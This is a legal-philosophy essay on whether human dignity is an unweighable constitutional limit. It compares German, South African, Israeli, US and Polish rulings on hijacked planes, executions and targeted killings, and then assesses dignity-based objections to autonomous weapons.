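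Arthur Chaskalson, president of South Africa's Constitutional Court, wrote the leading judgment in its death penalty case. *The Death Penalty and Public Opinion* explains that he relied on the right not to suffer cruel, inhuman or degrading punishment and linked it to the rights to life and dignity. Unlike the European Court of Human Rights, the South African court could not end its inquiry after finding a punishment inhuman, because the interim constitution then in force allowed parliament to limit all these rights if the limitation was reasonable and necessary. The state could therefore still try to justify executions.

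The state argued that death sentences deter murder, prevent murderers from killing again and satisfy the demand for retribution. Chaskalson found that the state had not shown that the death penalty deters murder materially better than life imprisonment, and that prison also keeps murderers from killing members of the public. The Constitutional Court Trust's *S v Makwanyane & Another (1995)* summarises his view that retribution cannot have the same weight as life and dignity, the most important rights in the Bill of Rights. Some of the judges assumed that most South Africans wanted to keep the death penalty, but the court still struck it down.

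Dignity therefore made the state's case much harder to prove. The court would still have had to weigh strong evidence that executions save lives, though that evidence might not have changed the result.

Chaskalson also accepted that the state may kill a hostage taker to save a hostage, since the law prefers the life of an innocent person to that of an aggressor. The German judges used similar reasoning about planes that carry only attackers. *Makwanyane* does not decide whether the state may kill the hostages to save a larger number of others. Since the present constitution also has a limitation clause, a South African government could at least argue that the state may do so. A court might well reject that argument, but would have to weigh it first.

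The Supreme Court of Israel went further in December 2006, when it applied proportionality to deliberate killing. The case concerned the army's "targeted killings" of people who planned, launched or committed terrorist attacks. According to the United Nations' summary of the judgment, *The Public Committee against Torture in Israel v. The Government of Israel*, these strikes sometimes also harmed innocent civilians. Aharon Barak, who later described dignity in German constitutional law as an absolute right, wrote the main opinion.

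The government argued that terrorists were "unlawful combatants" whom the army could attack at any time. The court rejected this, according to the International Commission of Jurists' *Israel High Court rules on targeted killings of terrorist suspects*. It held that suspects remain civilians and that the army may target them only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Barak added that unlawful combatants are not outside the law and that the state must honour their human dignity too.

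He still accepted that the state may sometimes kill them. In *Public Committee Against Torture v. Government*, Barak, Rivlin and Beinisch held that customary international law permits some targeted killings and forbids others. The military must examine each case beforehand, an independent body must investigate it afterwards, and the court may review the findings. Under the principle of proportionality, the army should arrest a suspect instead of killing him if it can do so without excessive risk, and the expected harm to bystanders must not be out of proportion to the military advantage.

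Barak illustrated the second point with a sniper shooting at people from his porch. Firing back may be proportionate even if it hits an innocent neighbour, but bombing the building and harming scores of residents would not be. Barak took the number of innocent victims into account, which the German judges refused to do for the passengers of a hijacked plane.

However, the two judgments do not flatly contradict each other. Barak applied international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, which permits some incidental civilian deaths, while the German judges expressly left war aside. The shot in Barak's example also only risked killing the neighbour, whereas everyone on board in the German case was practically certain to die. In Israel, dignity ensured that the people the army targeted kept some legal protection, but how much still depended on weighing.

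### A theme in American law

The United States Constitution does not mention dignity. The Supreme Court refers to it most often when interpreting the Eighth Amendment, which bans "cruel and unusual punishments". In *Trop v. Dulles* (1958), a soldier had lost his citizenship for deserting in wartime. Four of the nine justices, in the opinion that decided the case, wrote that the concept underlying the Amendment is "nothing less than the dignity of man" (quoted in Solitary Watch's *U.S. Supreme Court Cases*). They added that the Amendment takes its meaning from evolving standards of decency. *Dignity, the Eighth Amendment, and the Fourteenth Amendment* infers that the meaning of dignity in this case law changes with society.

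In later cases, the Court used the idea to limit particular punishments and prison conditions. *Solitary Confinement, Human Dignity, and the Eighth Amendment* cites *Brown v. Plata* (2011), in which the Court held that prisoners lose some liberties but keep "the essence of human dignity inherent in all persons". The Court upheld an order to reduce severe overcrowding in California's prisons. In *Kennedy v. Louisiana* (2008), it barred the death penalty for the rape of a child when the victim survives.

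But the Court has never held that dignity rules out the death penalty. In *Gregg v. Georgia* (1976), the leading opinion accepted that punishments must respect human dignity and still allowed executions for murder. South African judges started from a similar idea and reached the opposite result, which suggests that agreeing on the word "dignity" does little by itself to settle whether executions are lawful.

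An American prisoner also cannot win by proving only an affront to dignity, but must show that the state broke a specific guarantee, such as the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishments. Courts therefore seldom consider separately whether dignity may be outweighed. Ryan (2016), in *Taking Dignity Seriously*, finds that the Supreme Court has consistently placed the offender's dignity at the core of the Eighth Amendment, but calls the case law "a bit of a mess".

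### How widely the strict position is shared

Poland has the closest parallel to the German aviation case. In September 2008 its Constitutional Tribunal struck down a provision that allowed the authorities to shoot down hijacked civilian aircraft. The First President of the Polish Supreme Court brought the challenge, according to Mieczychowska's *Glosa do wyroku Trybunału Konstytucyjnego z dnia 30 września 2008 r*, a commentary that approves of the decision. The Tribunal's summary says the First President argued that nobody may value human lives by their number or by people's chances of survival.

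Szczepański explains in *The Constitutional Tribunal and terrorism* that the Polish Tribunal thought, however, that the authorities could still respond to such an attack without the provision. If innocent passengers were on board, the authorities could rely on necessity, the kind of defence that the Frankfurt court refused to Daschner. Polish law thus prevents parliament from authorising shooting down the plane in advance but may protect an official who orders it in an emergency, a question the German judges left open.

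Among these courts, only Germany's clearly treats dignity as a general limit that no competing interest can outweigh. The European Court of Human Rights is equally strict about torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, but that ban does not by itself prevent a state from comparing lives when it decides whom to save. Poland's court reached a result similar to Germany's on hijacked planes but left room for necessity. South African and Israeli courts allow dignity to be weighed against other interests, and Canada's Supreme Court tried dignity as a test for discrimination but later abandoned it. The claim that dignity forbids trading some lives for others is therefore not settled law outside Germany.

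| Court | Legal basis | Can other interests outweigh dignity? | Leading case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Constitutional Court, Germany | Article 1 of the Basic Law | No | Aviation security judgment (2006) |
| European Court of Human Rights | Article 3 of the Convention, which does not name dignity | No, for ill-treatment; killing falls under a separate test | *Gäfgen* (2010); *Bouyid* (2015) |
| European Court of Justice | General principle of EU law; now also Article 1 of the Charter | Not decided in *Omega*, where dignity was the reason for a restriction | *Omega* (2004) |
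| Constitutional Court of South Africa | Rights to dignity and life, with a limitation clause | Yes, but only for very strong reasons | *Makwanyane* (1995) |
| Supreme Court of Israel | Customary law of armed conflict | Dignity does not rule out killing that is proportionate | Targeted killings judgment (2006) |
| Supreme Court of the United States | Eighth Amendment, which does not name dignity | Seldom arises, because dignity is not a separate right | *Trop v. Dulles* (1958) |
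| Polish Constitutional Tribunal | Right to life; the challenge also invoked dignity | Parliament may not authorise the shooting, but necessity remains available | Case K 44/07 (2008) |

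## Is dignity really beyond balancing?

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court holds that nothing can outweigh dignity, but some German lawyers suspect that its judges still weigh competing interests at an earlier step, when they decide whether the state has infringed dignity.

The suspicion that courts do balance dignity comes from the structure of the doctrine. With most rights, a court asks whether the state has interfered with the right and then whether it had a good enough reason. With dignity there is no second step, because every interference counts as a violation. According to lecture notes from Universität Bonn, lawyers therefore have to screen out acceptable burdens when they define what dignity covers. Handcuffs, for example, humiliate a suspect a little, and if that counted as an interference with dignity, every arrest that used them would be unconstitutional. To allow them, a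 judge has to hold that they do not affect dignity at all, and a critic will suspect that the real reason is that the police need them.

### The case of the beard

Alexy (2015), in *Human Dignity and Proportionality Analysis*, gives an example from 1978. A defendant had let his hair and beard grow since his imprisonment, and the authorities altered them by force before showing him to witnesses. The Federal Constitutional Court found no violation of dignity because the interference was fairly mild, solving crimes was an "outweighing public interest", and the authorities did not aim to humiliate him.

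One of these reasons involves balancing if its force changes when the treatment stays the same but other people gain more or less from it. The mildness of a forced shave does not depend on what anyone gains, and neither does the absence of an intention to humiliate. Intention helps to show what kind of act it was, much as a surgeon's purpose distinguishes an operation from a stabbing. Alexy goes too far in treating any reliance on the reasons behind an act as proportionality. But the appeal to an outweighing public interest is plainly balancing, and the judges used it to decide whether there was a violation at all.

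The same test helps with a sentence from the 2006 aviation security judgment, in which the Federal Constitutional Court wrote that whether treatment violates dignity "must be determined in the individual case in light of the specific situation". This wording allows balancing but does not require it, so critics can cite it as evidence that the court balances dignity, but not as proof. Whether a killing is murder also depends on the situation, and courts do not decide this by counting the people who benefited.

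### Alexy's rule and principle

Alexy, a legal philosopher in Kiel, thinks judges cannot avoid balancing in dignity cases. He bases this on a distinction between rules and principles. A rule, such as a speed limit, either applies or does not. A principle requires people to achieve something as far as the facts and competing principles allow, and courts apply it by balancing.

In Alexy's view, Article 1 of the Basic Law contains both a principle and a rule. The principle is that the state must take all human beings seriously as persons, which it can do to a greater or lesser degree. The rule is that dignity is inviolable, but the state breaks this rule only if the principle outweighs whatever competes with it, such as public security. Nils Teifke objected that such a rule has no significance of its own. Alexy agrees, and considers this the point of his theory. Judges can truthfully write that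 nothing outweighs a violation of dignity, because they use the word "violation" only when dignity has outweighed the competing considerations.

He also finds the Court's absolute language contradictory. In 1973 it held that even public interests of greater weight cannot justify intruding on the core of private life. Alexy argues that if those interests weigh more in constitutional law, they must prevail. If they weigh more only politically, they could never have prevailed, and the special protection is superfluous. He overlooks that a rule can forbid the comparison. When a court rejects a claim because the deadline has passed, it applies a rule that bars it from weighing punctuality against justice in that case.

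Opponents say that dignity loses its value once courts can weigh it. Alexy answers with arithmetic. Each side of a conflict gets a score, which is the product of four numbers:

- how serious the harm to that side would be (1, 2 or 4);
- how important its principle is in the abstract (1, 2 or 4);
- how reliable the factual assumptions are (1, ½ or ¼);
- how reliable the legal and moral assumptions are (1, ½ or ¼).

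Each side has four factors with three possible values each, which allows 3⁴ = 81 combinations. In a tragic case, all four factors on dignity's side are at their maximum, so its score is 4 × 4 × 1 × 1 = 16. Only one of the 81 combinations on the other side also reaches 16. Alexy concludes that the state may interfere with dignity only in that combination.

The figure is less reassuring than it looks because it counts combinations without measuring how often each occurs. The one exception is the case for which people want an absolute rule, where the stakes are highest and nobody doubts the facts. The two scores are only equal in that case, but Alexy allows the interference when scores tie.

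### Herdegen's commentary

Matthias Herdegen made dignity flexible in a different way in his section on Article 1, which replaced Günter Dürig's in the leading commentary on the Basic Law in 2003. He accepts that everyone has a categorical claim to dignity but holds that the type and degree of protection can vary with the circumstances. Böckenförde (2004), in *Angriff auf Artikel 1 GG*, calls this the key sentence of the new version.

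On torture, for example, Bielefeldt (2004), in *Das Folterverbot im Rechtsstaat*, quotes Herdegen's view that threatening or inflicting physical harm may in some cases not violate the claim to dignity, because the purpose is to save life. On that reasoning, the police threat against the kidnapper Magnus Gäfgen might not have violated his dignity, but a Frankfurt court held that it did.

Herdegen does not claim that saving a life outweighs dignity. Gutmann (2010), in *Struktur und Funktion der Menschenwürde als Rechtsbegriff*, even cites his commentary to support the rule that courts may not weigh dignity against anything. But Herdegen's passage on torture fails the test from the beard case. In that passage, the same pain inflicted on the same prisoner violates dignity if officers want a confession, but might not if they want to find a hostage. The difference is the benefit to someone else,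 so this is the hidden balancing that critics describe.

Böckenförde, a former judge of the Constitutional Court, objected that if dignity's protection varies, so does its inviolability, even though it appears intact. He made a related complaint about Horst Dreier, who rejects all weighing of dignity but wanted to exclude embryos from its protection and protect them instead through the right to life, which parliament may limit. Böckenförde thought Dreier had designed this solution to reach the result he wanted. Narrowing whom dignity covers can thus give a lawyer the same freedom as varying its protection.

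The dispute continues, and Durner still presents it to students as the controversy between Herdegen and Böckenförde. The Court and most scholars reject any limits on dignity, while a minority would allow balancing outside an untouchable core.

### Why the attackers are a different case

The 2006 judgment held that dignity and the right to life barred the state from shooting down a plane with passengers on board, but not one carrying only attackers. In the attackers-only case, it struck down the shoot-down provision solely because the federation lacked the power to enact it. The judges relied on the attackers' responsibility twice. They first found that, because of it, the state would not be treating the attackers as mere objects. Then, in assessing proportionality, they used it to give less weight to the interference with the attackers' right to life.

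Only the second use is part of a balancing exercise, because the first does not depend on how many people the shooting would save. The attackers are responsible whether they threaten a full stadium or an empty warehouse, and the passengers are innocent in both cases. Killing the attackers to protect an empty warehouse might well be disproportionate, but it would still not treat them as objects. Responsibility can therefore explain why only the attackers' deaths are subject to balancing.

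But it does not explain every case. The judges relied on the attackers' "self-determined conduct", yet they noted that the law also covered incidents caused by mentally unstable people. A pilot in a psychotic episode may not be responsible for his actions. If the distinction depends on responsibility, the state may have to spare him even when he is alone on board. If the state may shoot him down, the relevant difference must be that he is the source of the danger and the passengers are not. Neither answer requires weighing, but the judges did not choose between them.

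Their claim that the state kills the passengers "as a means to save others" is weaker. Shooting down the plane would save the people on the ground just as well if the passenger seats were empty, so the passengers' deaths are a foreseen side effect that contributes nothing to the rescue. Gutmann helps to repair the argument by showing that German courts almost never find a violation of dignity on the ground that a person was used. They look for an injury to rights and interests that are fundamental to that person's existence. On this basis, the objection to the shooting is that the state knowingly disposes of innocent people's lives, whether or not it has any use for their deaths.

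### Why refusing to kill comes first

The people on the ground can object that they have dignity too. According to Lepsius, Otto Schily, interior minister when parliament passed the law, was among those who argued that the state has a constitutional duty to rescue them. If the state must protect every life, it is not obvious why its duty not to kill 100 people should rank above its duty to save 5,000.

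The Court replied that the duty to protect covers only constitutional means. Gutmann justifies that order by understanding dignity as a prohibition, not as a good that the state should produce in the largest possible quantity. More of one good may justify less of another, but a prohibition on degrading people limits what the state may do in pursuit of any good, including other people's dignity. Nobody can therefore demand protection that requires violating someone else's dignity, and Gutmann considers it a logical mistake to speak of "collisions" between one person's dignity and another's.

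This reply depends on a moral difference between killing and letting die. If the state shoots, it kills the passengers, whereas the hijackers kill the spectators if it holds fire. Most people accept a similar difference in medicine, where a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to provide organs for five dying ones.

One answer is that the difference between killing and failing to save matters less for a state than for an individual. A passer-by usually has no special duty to rescue strangers, but a state claims a monopoly on force and promises protection in return, so it must answer for a decision to keep its jets on the ground. *Hijacked Airplanes*, a critique of the 2006 judgment, distinguishes individuals from states for a related reason. It argues that a private person who shot down the plane would commit a criminal wrong, though the law should excuse it. When officials act to protect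 citizens, however, the rights of people on the ground to protection conflict with the passengers' rights not to be killed. The article concludes that arguments about rights cannot resolve this conflict, so the state may save the greater number.

As the critics say, a government's inaction is a choice, but a special duty to protect people does not by itself permit every means of doing so. A bodyguard may not kill a bystander to protect a client. The passengers also have a claim to the state's protection, as the judges emphasised. The critics argue more convincingly that this claim may be worthless to people whom nobody can rescue. If so, the defence of the judgment rests on the principle that the last minutes of a person's life deserve the same respect as all the others. Critics object that following this principle means sacrificing the people in the stadium for the sake of a few minutes.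 In an online debate, *Kant and shooting down hijacked airliners* (2011), the philosopher Chris Bertram dismissed the Kantian ban on shooting as foolish.

Other defenders worry about what follows from an exception. Bielefeldt argues that when a state permits torture in one extreme case, it creates a precedent for slightly less extreme ones. Dieter Grimm also used the ban on torture to defend unconditional protection against attempts to qualify it, in a lecture for the Basic Law's sixtieth anniversary. The argument is harder to apply to hijacked planes, which are much rarer than interrogations. But a statute that allows officials to shoot planes down gives them general permission before anyone knows the facts, and Lepsius approves of the judgment partly because it denies them that permission. Anyone who still feels compelled to shoot cannot claim that the law authorised it.

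### One plane and one stadium

Suppose hijackers are flying a plane with 100 passengers towards a stadium with 5,000 people in it. There is no time to evacuate, and a crash would kill everyone in the stadium and on the plane. If the plane is shot down now, the debris will fall on empty fields. The discussion below does not count the hijackers' deaths.

If the crash is certain, holding fire leads to 5,100 deaths and shooting leads to 100. Someone who only counts lives would therefore shoot, even if there were only one person in the stadium, because the passengers die either way.

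The numbers matter more when the hijackers' intentions are uncertain. If the passengers would survive a false alarm, shooting saves lives on average once the probability of a crash exceeds 100 ÷ 5,100, or about 2 per cent. If one in 50 such incidents were a real attack, shooting every time would kill 5,000 passengers, 4,900 of them on planes that threatened nobody, while never shooting would kill 5,100 people. The German law did not go nearly that far, since it allowed shooting only if the hijackers evidently intended to kill.

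According to the Federal Constitutional Court, the state must not shoot, whether the figure is 2 per cent or 100 per cent, but it must try everything else it lawfully can.

On Alexy's scale, the passengers' side scores 16 if shooting down the plane touches their dignity, a question he leaves open. If the crash is certain and the spectators' lives have the same abstract importance as dignity, their side also scores 16 and the state may shoot. If the crash is only plausible, the spectators' score falls to 8 and the state may not shoot. The same happens if the crash is certain but life ranks one level below dignity. A crowd of 50,000 would not raise the spectators' score, because the scale has no value above "serious".

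*Hijacked Airplanes* would allow officials to shoot down a plane to save the greater number of people. Herdegen's approach gives no definite rule. A judge could treat the purpose of saving lives as a reason to find no violation of dignity, but the sentences that Böckenförde and Bielefeldt quote from him set no threshold for doing so.

Lepsius doubts that a minister would ever face this choice. He estimates that after an alarm period of 15 minutes, fighter jets need about 15 more to reach a plane, while an airliner can cross Germany in an hour. That is a good argument against the 2005 law, but it does not help decide what the state may do if the jets arrive in time.

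### What "non-balanceable" can still mean

If "beyond balancing" means that nobody weighs anything when working out what dignity requires, the claim is false, and the beard case disproves it. Even Gutmann, who defends the absolute rule, admits that self-defence and emergency measures are borderline cases for his interpretation, and that the indefinite detention of dangerous offenders shows the problem especially clearly.

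One can still defend the narrower claim that once a court has settled that a certain kind of treatment violates dignity, no official may reopen the question on the grounds that more people would benefit. Alexy accepts something close to this. He thinks clear cases, such as racial persecution, produce fixed rules that courts can apply without weighing again, and he regards the object formula as a rule that resulted from balancing. A rule that resulted from balancing can still forbid the person applying it from balancing again.

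Alexy still differs from the German judges in holding that extreme facts can reopen a settled rule, at least in one of his 81 constellations. The judges do not allow this, so parliament may not authorise the killing of innocent passengers, however many people in the stadium it would save. In cases the judges have not yet decided, the doctrine does not stop them from considering the state's needs when they define a violation, as they did in the beard case.

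## Does a machine that chooses whom to kill violate dignity?

In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court barred the state from killing innocent passengers to save others, regardless of who gave the order. Opponents of autonomous weapons use dignity differently, arguing that a machine must not choose who dies, even where a human could lawfully have killed the same person.

Some autonomous weapons already exist, such as Israel's Harpy, which searches for radar emitters and destroys them. The dignity objection concerns weapons that would search for people in the same way, using a set of identifying sensor features called a target profile. A profile for people might consist of heat, weight or sound.

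Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, raised the objection in 2013. In his report to the United Nations Human Rights Council, he accepted that robots might in some ways fight more lawfully than soldiers. They would not panic or take revenge, and they could wait until someone shot at them before firing, but they might not notice that a soldier was surrendering. Heyns then assumed that the weapons could obey the law and would save lives on average, and asked whether it was still inherently wrong to let them decide whom to kill. If it was, he wrote, "no other consideration can justify" deploying them. Like the German limit, the one he proposed could not be weighed against other considerations, but his restricts who may decide.

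Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) likewise holds that the dignity concerns would remain even if the weapons made no errors. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, the German political scientists Rosert and Sauer count this as an advantage of arguing from dignity. A campaign that relies on the danger to civilians loses force as sensors improve, and it implies that nothing is wrong with using such weapons against soldiers. But opponents who argue from dignity cannot cite botched attacks and must explain what is wrong with an attack that hits only lawful targets. They have offered three different arguments, which they often conflate.

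### No human considers the death

In 2012 the philosopher Peter Asaro argued that international humanitarian law presupposes human fighters because its rules need interpretation. Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, illustrates this with the Red Cross guidelines on civilians who join in the fighting. An army may target such civilians only if their actions do enough harm to its operations, cause that harm directly and are designed to help one side against the other. Software can follow the rules of chess, but someone has to judge whether a farmer who hides rifles in a barn meets these conditions. Asaro concludes that a person must consider the evidence and reach an informed opinion before anyone is killed. He therefore considers a killing arbitrary if only a machine chose the target, even if the machine performs better than people do.

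Heyns argued on moral grounds that a human being must make the decision to use lethal force and reckon with each life lost, which a machine without "morality and mortality" cannot do. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), he drew on African human rights law to argue that the rights to life and dignity rule out full autonomy even if the machines target well. He also saw a threat to the dignity of the people in whose name the state kills, who lose the opportunity to make a moral decision. *Dignity, Ubuntu, Humanity and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) debate* reaches the same conclusion from *ubuntu*, an African idea of humanity.

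One reply is that a human does decide, because somebody sends the weapon out. Saxton (2016), in *(Un)Dignified Killer Robots?*, notes that even a South Korean sentry gun with a fully autonomous mode is there only because a commander put it there. The philosopher Robert Sparrow wants a ban on autonomous weapons but takes this reply seriously in *Robots and respect* (2016). He starts from Thomas Nagel's view that even in war, whatever we do to people must be aimed at them as subjects. If the robot is the killer, nobody stands in that relationship to the victim. But a robot that is not a moral agent looks more like a tool an officer uses to kill. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away probably does not know who is there either, and few people conclude that nobody decided to kill them.

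Sparrow adds that the more supporters of these weapons praise their ability to make complex choices without an operator, the less convincing it is to say that the weapons merely carry out the operator's intention. This is a good answer to anyone who makes both claims, but it does not apply to simpler weapons. Sparrow himself expects that some autonomous weapons will have no agency at all.

The other reply is that human soldiers often do not deliberate. Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, points out that calling every killing by a machine disrespectful begs the question. Opponents have to name something that people have and machines lack, and then explain why a respectful killing requires it. Lim considers emotion, since a robot cannot feel how grave it is to kill. But soldiers in battle rarely have time for such feelings, and the feelings they do have can make matters worse.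 He cites a helicopter gunner in Iraq who mistook a journalist's camera for a gun. If respect requires the right emotions at the moment of killing, many human soldiers do not meet that requirement either.

Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, suggests that the real source of people's unease is the machine's lack of consciousness. He imagines a machine that calculates at length how to preserve life and risks its own destruction to avoid killing. It would take more account of human life than an exhausted soldier does, yet Heyns would presumably still object because the machine experiences nothing. Haiden thinks this lack of consciousness explains the objection but doesn't justify it. It remains unclear why the victim's dignity should depend on whether the killer is conscious.

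Defenders can answer that people, unlike machines, are capable of reflection. That is a reason to require human deliberation when there is time. Heyns himself complained that delegation removes a moment of deliberation "in those cases where it may be feasible". An army planning to kill a particular commander has hours to think, while a soldier under fire has perhaps a second. A duty to deliberate when possible is plausible, but it is weaker than a limit that applies to every killing.

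### The victim becomes data

The argument about data comes closest to the object formula. Rosert and Sauer cite Article 1 of the Basic Law and argue that an autonomous weapon treats any victim, soldier or civilian, as an object by reducing them to a data point. Human Rights Watch adds that developers decide which sensor readings will count as a target before anyone's life is at stake, and that when the weapon fires, nobody considers the value of the individual's life. Günter Dürig, who shaped the object formula, had similarly worried about language that described people as things to be registered or shot down.

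Representing people as data does not by itself degrade them. A heart monitor reduces a patient to a few numbers, and doctors use it because they care about the patient. Human soldiers also choose targets by category. A rifleman who fires at a distant man in enemy uniform knows only that the man belongs to the enemy's army, and international humanitarian law does not normally require the rifleman to know more.

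In a 2018 post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, doubts that any familiar idea of dignity singles out machines. If dignity is the value people have because they can govern their own lives, a rifle bullet destroys it as thoroughly as a robot does. If dignity is a high rank that all humans share, it could be degrading to be killed by something lower, but then a fatal virus would violate dignity too, which Pop finds counter-intuitive. She recommends avoiding the word in this debate until people agree on what it means. A supporter of the rank-based view could reply that a virus is not something a state sends. Pop's example therefore does not refute that view, but it does show that the wrong must lie in what the state does, not simply in what kind of thing causes the death.

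Decision-support systems are a harder problem for the data argument. Human Rights Watch notes that armies already use software that picks out possible targets, for example from mobile phone locations, and that it relies on the same processes as an autonomous weapon would. A human then formally decides, but if an analyst approves a strike because of a pattern in someone's phone records, the victim is as much a data point as if an autonomous weapon had chosen them.

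The argument about data therefore combines two objections with different remedies. The first is that the targeting criteria are bad, which better criteria would fix. For example, a target profile that marks every man of fighting age near a certain road is unlawful because it ignores whether the men are civilians, and an officer who applied it with binoculars would be just as wrong. The second objection is that no person applied the criteria, even if they are lawful and accurate. This repeats the argument that a human must deliberate.

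### Nobody can show mercy

Soldiers sometimes spare an enemy whom they could lawfully kill. Heyns feared that an army of robots would do only what the law requires. Human Rights Watch adds that most people have a strong resistance to killing, which protects lives beyond what the law requires. A person targeted by a robot would have nobody to ask for mercy.

Surrender is a separate issue from mercy. IHL already forbids attacks on soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. A weapon that cannot recognise surrender breaks that rule, so we can condemn it without appealing to dignity. Haiden imagines a weapon that reliably stops attacking when people throw down their arms. Surrendering to it might be safer than surrendering to humans, who may abuse or kill their prisoners.

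Mercy goes beyond the duty to accept surrender, as when a sniper lets an enemy soldier finish a cigarette. Saxton, following the just war theorist Michael Walzer, replies that such acts are admirable but not morally required in war. If the sniper may shoot, the soldier has no right to be spared, and it is hard to see how losing the chance of mercy violates his dignity. An opponent of autonomous weapons can say that the soldier has a right to that chance, even if he has no right to mercy itself. But a soldier under artillery fire has no such chance either, because the gunners cannot see or hear him.

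The remaining concern is about war as a whole. Saxton concedes that more people may die if many human soldiers hold back and machines do not. This is a serious reason for caution, but it would disappear if the machines killed fewer people, so it cannot support an objection that is supposed to apply regardless of the results.

### Artillery, mines and carpet bombing

One difficulty for all three arguments is that they also seem to condemn weapons that armies have used for generations. Saxton asks whether infantrymen killed by machine guns in the First World War died with more dignity than victims of an autonomous gun would. Lim quotes a similar question from the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who compares death by robot with being bludgeoned, set on fire or hit by a cruise missile.

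Carpet bombing is the comparison least favourable to human decision-makers. Bomber crews cover a whole district instead of aiming at particular targets. Their commanders may have deliberated for weeks, but nobody has considered the death of any individual. To the planners, the residents are part of an area on a map, and no plea from the ground can reach the crew. An accurate autonomous weapon that attacked only soldiers would do no worse on any of these points and would kill far fewer civilians. Humans would also choose where to send the weapon and when to activate it, just as they choose which district to bomb and release the bombs.

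Landmines are even closer to autonomous weapons. A mine reacts to pressure, so weight is in effect its target profile, and whoever lays it cannot know whom it will kill. According to Heyns, states banned anti-personnel mines partly because of this missing human decision. Rosert and Sauer instead say the campaign for the ban succeeded by presenting mines as weapons that cannot distinguish a soldier from an innocent civilian. Modern IHL forbids carpet bombing of towns for much the same reason. Neither ban therefore offers much support for the view that a machine must not kill even when it correctly distinguishes soldiers from civilians.

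A critic of autonomous weapons can accept the comparison and condemn the older weapons as well. Sharkey thinks that autonomous weapons compromise dignity but are not unique in this, and she mentions the view that war in general violates it. The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, whose 2016 criticism she describes, ties dignity more narrowly to a short list of individual rights, such as freedom from severe humiliation and a minimum quality of life. Unpredictable weapons overhead could violate these rights if they terrified civilians severely enough, but so can remotely piloted drones. Birnbacher thinks it makes no difference to the victims whether a machine or a bomber crew makes the decision.

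Rosert and Sauer reject this conclusion. They believe that people have a right to be recognised as human in death, and that this recognition matters even more for the society doing the killing. If no soldier has to live with having killed, citizens may lose awareness of what their state is doing. The second reason is more convincing, but it concerns the character and politics of the attacking society. Under that argument, a machine could kill without violating the victim's dignity if the society stayed aware of its killings in some other way, such as by publishing and investigating every death.

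One real difference between an autonomous weapon and a shell is that the weapon picks out a person, whereas a gunner picks a place, and physics and chance determine who dies there. Sparrow's definition covers only weapons complex enough that, even when they work perfectly, some uncertainty remains about whom they will attack and why. If the software singles out only people whom soldiers could lawfully attack, it is difficult to explain why killing them by chance would be more respectful, though some people may find it worse to be singled out by software.

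### What the use of a robot expresses

Sparrow thinks the best remaining argument rests on convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is a war crime, although the dead feel nothing, because it expresses contempt, and what counts as mutilation depends partly on custom. Sparrow argues that most people now see sending a robot to kill someone as treating that person like vermin, and that this shared understanding is enough to make it disrespectful. He relies on survey evidence of public hostility. Rosert and Sauer report that 71 per cent of Germans opposed handing control of weapons to AI in a 2018 poll.

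An argument from convention avoids the problem with artillery because conventions need not be consistent. People can regard one way of killing as contemptuous and another as merely terrible. But the argument depends on attitudes that may change once the weapons become familiar. Haiden also doubts that using such a weapon always sends the same message. He compares the case to a newspaper that sends a critic with no appreciation of music to review a pianist. The pianist may feel insulted, or may be pleased because the critic is widely read and will help his career. Similarly, using a very accurate weapon might express concern for the people it spares.

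Kahn (2022) argues in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* that dignity can require the use of autonomous weapons. He imagines an officer in a just war who must capture a position. The only soldiers available would probably attack civilians, whereas an advanced autonomous weapon would distinguish civilians from fighters with high accuracy. In a second case, the soldiers are well disciplined but the machine is more accurate. If taking the position would also prevent mass atrocities, Kahn thinks the officer must use the machine in both cases, as long as nothing else counts against it.

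His argument depends on ranking violations of dignity. Torture, rape and slavery violate what he calls basic dignity, because they damage a person's ability to lead a self-directed life. He puts the failure to protect civilians from attack in the same group. Sending a robot against enemy soldiers may express contempt for them, but he considers this a lesser violation and thinks preventing basic violations comes first.

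A defender of the German doctrine would reject this step, because it justifies one violation of dignity as a way to prevent another. Kahn can respond that the soldiers would die in any case and that only the manner of their deaths is in question. Someone who insists on human killers must then explain to the civilians why they should bear a greater risk so that enemy soldiers can be killed by humans. Asking the civilians what they prefer does not settle the matter because, as Sparrow observes, if people choose robots because the alternative is a brutal army, the attacker has coerced their consent. He also rejects the idea that a weapon is acceptable simply because it makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do, since soldiers have no right to make those mistakes either.

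### Four people and the 2006 judgment

Most of these arguments come from moral philosophy. To see whether German constitutional law supports them, one can apply the reasoning of the 2006 judgment to four people whom an armed drone might kill. In the first version of each case, a human operator selects the target, and in the second, software does so under the same rules. The last two cases extend the reasoning to war, on which the judges did not rule.

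Suppose gunmen holding a woman hostage in a house are about to fire a rocket at a crowded square. Destroying the house would save many people but would certainly kill her. Like the airline passengers, she has done nothing to cause the danger and cannot escape it, so the state may not kill her, however many people are in the square. The strike would be unlawful whether a machine chose it or a human operator did after thinking carefully about her life.

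If the gunman is alone in the house, the only person at risk is an attacker. The judges allowed the state to kill hijackers because holding them responsible for an attack they could stop treats them as subjects. This part of the ruling shows that a deliberate killing can be compatible with dignity, but Haiden cites the part about the passengers and does not discuss the part about the hijackers.

Opponents of autonomous weapons can draw their best argument from the attacker's case. They can argue that only a person can hold someone responsible, so a machine that kills an attacker merely removes a source of danger. The judgment, however, relies only on what the attackers have done and on their ability to turn back, and a weapon could in principle take both into account. If the drone warns the gunman and holds fire when he puts the rocket down, his fate still depends on his own conduct. That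 would no longer be true if the drone attacked him because of his body heat, or if a human sniper ignored his surrender. The reasoning thus imposes conditions on how the state may kill an attacker but does not require a human to apply them.

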